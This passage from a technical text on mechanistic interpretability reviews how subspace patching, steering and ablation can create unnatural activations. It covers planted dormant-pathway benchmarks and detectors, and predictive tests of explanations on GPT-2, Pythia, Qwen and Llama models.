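Suppose DAS finds a subspace at layer 8, and patching it from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" makes the model answer "are". Suppose also that the alignment map is a rotation, works on nouns it was not trained on, and fails on an untrained copy of the network. The patch may still have created an activation that no sentence produces, and the later layers may have responded to it in a way they never respond to ordinary text. In that case, the experiment would reveal little about how the model normally chooses verbs, even though the output matched the prediction.

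### How two ordinary activations combine into an unusual one

Patching a whole activation inserts a vector that the network really computed on some input. A subspace patch instead builds a new vector out of parts of two others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show what can go wrong. Let every activation of one class lie within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$, in two dimensions. The source activation is $c + (r, 0)$ and the target is $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the circle. If the researcher copies the first coordinate of the source into the target, the result is $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

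$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$$

These two points are the worst case. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher pairs them at random, about 9.5% of patches land outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids the problem is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because only such a box allows every value of one coordinate to occur with every value of the others. Correlated coordinates break this condition. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the coordinates had a covariance of 0.9 within each class, so they seldom differed by much. Copying one coordinate from an unrelated activation of the same class makes the typical difference between the two coordinates about three times as large.

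To see how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third is a variant of DAS. For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. As a baseline, they computed the same distance between two sets of natural activations.

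All three methods exceeded the baseline. The plot for mean-difference patching shows the layer with the smallest distance, so the researchers did not choose an unfavorable case. They add that the result does not invalidate the methods or disprove their published claims, since distance does not show how the altered activation affected later layers.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call any departure from the natural distribution a divergence. They consider a divergence harmless if it changes nothing that the claim depends on, and pernicious if it makes the intervention work through computation that the network does not use on ordinary inputs or causes a change that appears only in other contexts.

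The clearest harmless cases lie in the behavioural null-space. Let $\psi$ be the rest of the network after the patched layer, and let $X$ be a set of activations. The null-space is the set of changes that make no difference to the output for any activation in $X$:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Two numbers in an activation might normally rise and fall together, with later layers using only the sign of the second. A patch may pair a high first number with a low but still positive second one. No input produces that pair, but the output doesn't change.

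For the pernicious case, Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand. An activation of four numbers feeds three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network classifies an input as A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is $\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding $\delta$ to the class B activations should make the network classify them as A.

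| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

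Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural activations, while the second uses $u_1$, which also responds to an ordinary member of class A. A single steering vector can therefore work through the normal route on one prompt and an abnormal route on another, and a 100% success rate would not show the difference.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving each patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and running the network again. In both cases the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero and the success disappears. They conclude that the divergence had caused the effect. That conclusion is safe for the first patch but less so for the second, because the mixture is itself a state that no input produces, so the check can also erase a success that went through an ordinary unit.

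A patch can also change the network's behavior in ways that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third possible answer and a number representing context to the network. With the first patched activation, the network still answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gives the third answer, which ordinary inputs never receive when the context value is below 1. Testing the patch only at low context values would miss this problem.

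Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a company only wants to know whether adding $\delta$ makes a model answer "A", it doesn't matter which units produce the answer. But to support the claim that class A inputs normally reach their answer by having more of $\delta$, the intervention must work through the same mechanism those inputs normally use. Even a null-space change can mislead a researcher who studies a layer's individual weights, because each weight's contribution can change while their sum stays the same. A researcher may also leave the natural distribution on purpose, for instance to confirm that the network ignores a direction.

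### The dispute over dormant pathways

The argument over whether this happens to real subspace patches predates Grant and colleagues' terms, and tests in 2025 and 2026 continued it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) started it by showing how a patch can combine two directions that are each useless alone. The activation along the first direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect downstream, so the paper calls this direction causally disconnected. The activation along the second, which the paper calls dormant, barely varies on ordinary inputs but would change the output if set to an unusual value. A patch along the sum of the two directions uses the difference along the first to push the activation along the second to an unusual value, which changes the output.

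In an example network with three hidden units, an input $x$ produces the activations $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. A researcher patches activations from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
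|---|---|---|
| Third unit alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches give the predicted output. In the second, however, the unit that normally carries the signal still has the value 1, and a unit that is zero on every ordinary input contributes 4 of the output's total of 5.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The name mover heads described earlier select a name using a signal from heads in earlier layers about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search two places in layer 8 for a single direction that carries this signal. One was inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the other was the residual stream, the running vector that every component adds its output to at each position.

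Each patch's score is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name. Zero means no change, and more than 100% means the model came on average to prefer the other name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that affects its output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
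| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect vanishes when the patch leaves out the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation does nothing useful. If the MLP carried the signal in ordinary runs, patching the whole activation should have copied it. In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. Makelov and colleagues consider that site safer because all information from earlier layers has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction inside it, with an even stronger effect.

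They expect such directions to be common. Any MLP between two communicating components receives the signal, even if it plays no part in the task. Its hidden layer usually has four times as many dimensions as its output, so about three quarters of the hidden layer's directions affect nothing downstream, which gives a search many disconnected directions to use.

The same construction also matters for fact editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts and used DAS to find an MLP direction that made the model answer, say, "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The patches worked, but the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They then proved that every such patch has an equivalent weight edit, of the form $W' = W + ab^{\top}$, that gives the same MLP output at the patched word. Such an edit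 can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain why locating a fact does not predict where editing it works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the three-unit network. The direction that contains only the third unit is the right answer, but the output ignores part of it. With that part removed, the patch changed the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejected a correct explanation. They argue more generally that natural activity varies in many directions, some of which later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation need not avoid those directions.

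Repeating the calculation for the bad direction gives 2.6, so in this example the test ranks the bad direction above the good one. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation also rescaled the remaining part to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. With rescaling, both patches give exactly 5, because the output is a single number and the rescaled patch copies all of it. With or without this rescaling, the test fails to tell the good direction from the bad one. This supports the objection to the test but doesn't show whether real patches use dormant pathways.

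Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of these prompts right, while they routinely see an IIA of around 85% in their own work. They read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. This is a fair criticism of the name experiment, but it does not apply to the fact patches, which did change the model's answers.

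Much of the remaining disagreement is about which claim the patch is meant to support. The patched state (3, 2, 1) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), which lies in the null-space of the output weights and so doesn't change the output. This divergence is harmless if the claim is that the direction controls the output, but pernicious if the claim is that these two units carry the signal in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues would say that both patches reveal how the network works, while Makelov and colleagues want to know which one describes what it ordinarily does, as a reader comparing two methods usually does too.

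### Planting pathways to find out which patches use them

The two sides could not agree on how to recognise a bad patch because nobody knew, for a real network, which successful patches were bad. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added the hidden pathways themselves, so they knew which patches were bad. Their study is a recent preprint. Because the pathways were planted, it can show which detectors work when a hidden pathway exists, but not how often networks develop one.

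They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks. One is verb agreement, in prompts like "The keys near the cabinet". The other is choosing "he" or "she" after prompts like "The king from Paris said that". To plant a pathway, they pick a layer after the site of the intervention and a direction $u$ in the input to that layer's MLP. They record the largest reading along $u$ that any benchmark prompt produces, set a threshold $b$ slightly above it, and add a unit that computes

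$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to the MLP at the last position of the prompt. If the largest natural reading is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.2, the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. An intervention that pushes the reading to 5.0 activates it at 0.8, and the unit then pushes the model towards some word. Each configuration has 24 such units. Half watch directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them just by overshooting. The rest watch directions along which natural activations hardly vary.

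The four families of pathway differ in where the units send their output:

- **Silent** pathways act on the answer through new units.
- **Hijack** pathways add to the input of one existing neuron.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the same push over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep every neuron within the range it covers on ordinary prompts, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

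Liu and Chen run each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. Suppose a patch is meant to make the model output "she". If the log ratio is 2.0 in favor of "she" with the pathways on but 0.5 in favor of "he" with them off, they label the result a wrong-mechanism success. If the model still outputs "she" with the pathways off, they count the success as genuine.

They ran about 1.4 million interventions, including full patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths, and several kinds of DAS. They then tested how well each proposed warning sign distinguishes interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes.

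### Distance at the patched site is a poor guide

Distance from natural activations was an unreliable warning sign in Liu and Chen's tests. They measured the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one, and also the local-PCA distance, which fits a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural activations and measures how far the patched one lies from it. On the gender task, both measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Neither exceeded 0.62 on verb agreement.

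A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A plausible reason, suggested by Liu and Chen, is that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking shift in activations, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

Distance can be informative when failed interventions are counted too. When Liu and Chen included them, the local-PCA distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting whether a planted pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. An intervention far from the natural distribution is more likely to have activated a dormant pathway. But readers of a paper are usually deciding whether to believe a successful intervention, and distance doesn't help them do that.

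Grant and colleagues proposed a better procedure, which isolates the unnatural part of a patched activation, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether it changes their outputs. In a small synthetic network, at a setting that caught 90% of pernicious changes, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless null-space changes, whereas distance measures flagged 93 to 100% of them. In the language models, its AUROC among successful interventions ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway. That is too erratic for a researcher who doesn't know what kind of pathway to expect.

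### Clamping the later layers

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), Liu and Chen's own detector, looks for trouble after the patched site. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record, for each later MLP neuron, the range it covers when the model gives a particular answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin, the log ratio $LD$ between the two possible answers.
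3. Run the intervention again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer, one layer at a time.
4. Compare the new margin, $LD_{\Pi}$, with the old one.

The score is the lost margin as a share of the typical margin on ordinary prompts:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\Pi})\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|LD(x)|}$$

If the patched model prefers "are" by 3.5, the clamped model prefers it by 0.5, and the typical margin is 4, HPC is (3.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. Most of the preference therefore depends on neuron activity that doesn't occur when the model outputs "are" without patching. A change in the null-space scores zero because later neurons never respond to it. HPC can be computed without labels or knowledge of the pathways.

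The table gives AUROCs for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, in which at least one neuron leaves its natural range. For the last column, Liu and Chen add an initial step that moves each later layer's activity onto the flat surface through its 30 nearest natural neighbours, to catch unusual combinations of activity.

| Model and task | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | With the extra step, in-range pathways |
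|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Small, agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

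Liu and Chen present the high scores in the first column as a sanity check. Clamping a silent unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same operation as switching the pathway off to create the label. The in-range family is the real test, because the detector cannot rely on any single neuron leaving its natural range, and clamping mostly fails it. The extra step helps in the Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but on Qwen's gender task no detector was reliably better than guessing.

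Some of these figures are also less stable than they look. The GPT-2 results for visible pathways on the agreement task are based on 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes per family. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 gender results instead of averaging over configurations, the scores for visible pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card lowered the score for clamping from 0.86 to 0.76. HPC covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads.

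### A search for directions tends to find the shortcut

The benchmark also gives evidence about how far to trust a high IIA. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on the planted pathways, which were easier to exploit than the model's own. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen.

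In another test, DAS was not allowed to use the 32 directions along which the activations vary most, or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If the real signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the gender task, this restricted version still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples with visible pathways, and at least three quarters of those successes relied mainly on the pathways.

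This reproduces the effect that Makelov and colleagues described, in cases where the right answer is known. It also weakens the argument that bad directions can be recognized by their low IIA, because DAS succeeded on 87 to 91% of gender examples in GPT-2 while relying almost entirely on planted pathways. It doesn't show whether natural networks contain shortcuts that are equally easy to find.

### What the test finds in unmodified models

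Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the same four models without planted pathways and counted how many successful interventions scored above 1. A score above 1 means that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1 in any model and task.

To interpret such a low figure, they applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94% of the successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The natural models therefore show little sign of neurons leaving their normal ranges to produce a success, but they could still contain many in-range pathways, nearly all of which this test would miss.

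Results for restricted DAS were more mixed. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times when the researchers excluded only one of the main directions, and none of those successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal occupies more than one direction, as Wu and colleagues would expect. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1, all at the last position of the prompt. Full patches at that position produced no successes that scored above 1.

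Liu and Chen call these candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they cannot confirm that Qwen reached its answers by an abnormal route. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to the clamping itself. Still, a claim about Qwen based on this kind of restricted search would need more support.

### Choosing replacement values that disturb less

Ablation can also put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach, because the researcher has to replace the removed value with something. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm caused by false information in the replacement. This information may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or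 it may conflict with information from other components and produce a state that never occurred in training.

One remedy is resampling, as in causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022. This method tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with ones from other real inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If a researcher believes that a component conveys only whether the subject is singular or plural, they would replace its activation on "The keys" with its activation on "The dogs", and the verb should stay plural. Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing as keeping tests on the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that introduce divergent states on purpose. Both descriptions can be right, because each replacement is natural by itself, but activations from different sentences may form a combination that no sentence produces.

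Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with a constant chosen to do the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output when component $A$ is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far they differ. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation also ignore the prompt, and Li and Janson prove that none of them can produce a smaller loss. Resampling amounts to drawing constants at random, and the average loss over those constants cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Any extra loss under another method must therefore be spoofing.

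For the median component on the task with two names in GPT-2 Small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. By this measure, the replacement caused more than four fifths of the loss measured under resampling for a typical component.

When two results conflict, optimal ablation can show that an apparently vital component matters little. It can't show that a component matters if another method found that ablating it had no effect, because optimal ablation never gives a larger loss than the other methods. It also doesn't guarantee that the network stays in a state it normally reaches, because it uses the constant that best preserves the output, whether or not any input would produce that constant.

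### Keeping a learned patch close to natural activations

For DAS, the researcher can change what the search rewards. Grant and colleagues add a term called the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch should give the activation a plural subject and leave the rest of the sentence alone, they average natural activations from inputs with exactly those properties, and penalise the patch for landing far from that average. The total is

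$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the seven-billion-parameter model, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a small synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs on a harder synthetic task, the runs with less divergence also transferred better to classes they had not seen, with divergence accounting for 73% of the variation.

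The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's finding that bad successes often lie close to natural activations makes that warning more serious. Liu and Chen instead tried penalizing unnatural activity in the later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they applied the same penalty to restricted DAS, 92 to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on those pathways. A penalty can steer the search towards the real mechanism if the search can reach it, but it cannot make the results of a search in the wrong place trustworthy. Nobody has yet tested Liu and Chen's penalty on a larger model.

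A cheaper option is to leave the intervention as it is and attach a warning. The Mahalanobis distance suits this purpose because it measures departure in units of natural variation:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5. The second point's is larger because its coordinates differ from the average in opposite directions, although the two coordinates are positively correlated. A flag based on Mahalanobis distance would correctly pick out that point. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, however, the distance's AUROC among successful interventions ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Researchers can use the flag to choose which interventions to examine more closely, but the absence of a flag does not show that an intervention left the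 network in a state it normally reaches.

### A checking procedure

These checks matter most when an intervention had an effect. An unnatural state can easily produce an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use, so the effect may not show that the network normally uses what was changed. When an ablation has no effect, an unnatural state is a less likely explanation than incomplete removal or self-repair.

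The researcher first writes down whether the claim is about control or about the network's ordinary mechanism. A claim about control needs only the check in other contexts. For a claim about mechanism, the researcher runs the quick comparisons first, then clamping together with a positive control. For the positive control, the researcher plants a visible pathway in a copy of the model and confirms that the test detects it. Without that control, finding no pathway may only mean that the test was too weak.

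| Check | Result that counts as failure | What it does to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole activation at the same site | The subspace patch works and the full patch does not | Suspend the claim that this site carries the variable, and repeat the test in the residual stream |
| Compare distances with a natural baseline | The patched activations lie much further out than natural ones | Require the clamping test before accepting the result. A pass here does not replace that test |
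| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | Most of the effect disappears | Withdraw the claim about the ordinary mechanism and keep the claim about control, unless later layers may have reacted to the clamping |
| Run the same test on a planted pathway | The test does not detect it | Treat a clean clamping result as uninformative |
| Replace an ablated value with the optimal constant | The loss nearly vanishes | Attribute the original effect to the replacement value, and stop counting it as evidence that the network uses the component |
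| Repeat the intervention in other contexts | The output changes in ways the claim did not predict | Limit the claim to the contexts tested |
| Look at how the researchers found the direction | The search excluded the directions where the signal probably lies | Give its successes no weight without independent evidence |

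## Testing explanations on behaviour they were not fitted to

Even if both teams' results at layer 8 pass the checks on their interventions, their explanations may still disagree, because each team tested its explanation on the kind of sentence it had used to find it. A predictive test uses new inputs. Without changing either explanation, the researcher works out what each implies for inputs on which they differ, then runs the unaltered network on those inputs.

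*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented translation model to show why explanations have to be tested on new inputs. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but the Spanish translation needs one. In the model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a single neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine "el". One researcher could claim that the neuron detects doctors, which would make the model biased, and another that it detects men, which would not. Both claims fit every training sentence. Ablating the neuron doesn't show which claim is right, because both researchers already agree that it controls "el".

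A sentence about a female doctor can test whether a neuron detects doctors or men. The neuron should be active if it detects doctors and inactive if it detects men, and a sentence about a male nurse should produce the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues argue that only such differing predictions can show which explanation should guide a repair. They call prediction the strongest form of evaluation because the researcher derives the expected result from the proposed mechanism before the test, instead of summarising performance afterwards.

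### New inputs and new interventions

IIA also measures how well an explanation predicts behaviour, but only under interventions, such as whether the model will answer "are" if someone overwrites a given subspace. A predictive test, as meant here, concerns the model's own response, such as whether it will answer "are" when it reads a given sentence. Sutter and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar names tested predictions about interventions, since it patched activations between new sentences and did not try to predict the model's answers without patching.

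Predicting the network's response to a new sentence avoids two of the problems described earlier. An ordinary run cannot put the network in a state that no input produces, and it uses no alignment map that could itself compute part of the algorithm. But a new sentence changes many things in the network at once, whereas a patch changes one. A correct prediction therefore supports the explanation as a whole, including its assumptions about how the input sets each variable, but provides little evidence about any single component.

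### Setting up the test

Let the first team's explanation be that the model chooses the verb using the number the probe reads at layer 8, and the second team's that the model gets the number by another route. The probe is right on 98% of sentences, so the two explanations nearly always imply the same verb. They differ when the probe misreads the subject. If it reads "singular" on "The keys to the old cabinet by the door", the first explanation implies "is" and the second implies "are". A researcher could then proceed as follows:

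1. Freeze both explanations, including the layer, the probe's weights and any thresholds.
2. Choose a population of new inputs, such as sentences with two phrases between subject and verb, and a rule for sampling from it.
3. Record what each explanation implies for every sampled sentence before looking at the model's verbs.
4. Keep the sentences on which the explanations differ. If the probe misreads 2% of them, 5,000 sentences will yield about 100.
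5. Add a rival prediction that needs no knowledge of the mechanism, such as one based on the model's confidence in its answer.
6. Compare all the predictions with the verbs the model chose.

Since "is" and "are" are the only options, one explanation has to be right on each of the 100 sentences. A score of 55 to 45 would mean that neither explanation predicts the model's answers well. If the model answers "is" on most of these sentences, that still does not quite prove the first team's case, because a sentence that causes the probe to err may also cause the model's actual mechanism to err. The researcher should compare the model's error rate on these sentences with its error rate on similar sentences that the probe read correctly. If the model errs on 60% of the misread sentences and 55% of the others, the probe's reading explains very little.

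### Predicting which answers will be correct

Geiger and colleagues' theory leaves open whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts helps predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting which prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways, keeping the correct method for finding the answer the same.

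| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names; new wording |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Another language; example cities from a single country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Renamed options; a misleading fifth option |
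| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages; new wording |

Huang and colleagues scored each method's predictions by AUROC on test sets that each had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The two kinds of baseline were confidence scores, which average the log probabilities of the words in the model's answer, and correctness probes, which are trained on activations from right and wrong answers, typically at the last token of the prompt.

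Huang and colleagues' first new method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variable that a correct solution needs. In the task with names, that variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method works in four steps:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to find the subspace that holds the variable.
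2. Run the model on the new prompt $x$ and save its values in that subspace.
3. Patch them into runs on $k$ of the familiar prompts, $b_1$ to $b_k$.
4. Count how often the output matches the algorithm's.

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}(b_i;\, Z \leftarrow Z(x)) = \mathcal{H}(b_i;\, V \leftarrow V(x))\big]$$

This is the formula for IIA with the new prompt as the only source. Suppose the answer to the new prompt is the name that appears first in it. Patching its position value into "Mary and John were working at the office. Mary decided to give a book to" should then change the answer from "John" to "Mary". If patches into 18 of 20 familiar prompts give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. The researcher can take the position from the model's own answer, so the correct answer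 doesn't have to be known. The interventions are used only to compute the score, which predicts how the model does on an ordinary run.

The second method, value probing, avoids the repeated runs. It trains a linear classifier $\tau$ on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace. The labels are "first" and "second", not "right" and "wrong". On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likeliest value:

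$$f(x) = \max_i \tau(x)_i$$

A reading of 97% "first" gives 0.97 and suggests a correct answer, while 55% gives 0.55 and suggests that the model has not clearly computed either value.

### How the methods fared on unfamiliar prompts

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier baselines. In the task with names, it scored 0.999 on familiar prompts and 0.997 with Chinese names. The other methods did much worse:

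| Method | Familiar prompts | Chinese names | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.650 |
| Correctness probe, last token | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.444 |
| Correctness probe, background variables | 0.737 | 0.541 | 0.749 |
| Correctness probe, causal variable | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.665 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 | 0.805 |

The last-token probe and the probe on the causal variable are the same kind of classifier, trained on the same labels. Moving the probe to a site the model is known to use improved its score by about 0.2 in both changed settings. This is better evidence for the value of causal features than the success of counterfactual simulation, because that method also differs from the baselines in other ways. On reworded prompts, however, a probe on background variables, which have no role in the proposed algorithm, outperformed the probe on the causal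 variable.

In the price task, scores on familiar prompts would have been a poor guide to choosing a method. The last-token probe scored 0.955 on those prompts, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while the better version of counterfactual simulation scored 0.856.

Causal features helped much less on the MMLU exam questions. On familiar questions, the confidence score reached 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. When the questions had a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation led, but only by 0.810 to 0.770. Huang and colleagues suggest that causal features helped less because MMLU mixes subjects such as law and algebra, which share little except the multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option and leaves out how it solves the problem.

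The Harry Potter task was similar. On reworded prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 and the confidence score 0.739, a gap smaller than the variation between repetitions. With longer passages, a confidence score based on the words of the answer reached 0.931, while a last-token probe scored 0.830. In this task and MMLU, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, so the "causal" probe and the last-token probe read nearly the same information, and their scores differed by at most 0.002. Information about the mechanism improves a method little when most of the mechanism is unknown, or when the default probe location is already the right one.

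Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with AUROC across many candidate sites. Sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until IIA came close to 1. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model easily computes the values there even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. If two methods place the same variable at different sites with similar IIA, Huang and colleagues would prefer the site that better predicts correctness.

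### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The results so far favour the ranking of interventions above correlations, since features with a causal role gave the more robust predictions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a case that complicates it. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if

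$$o(n) = c(n)$$

and the nesting rule also requires

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

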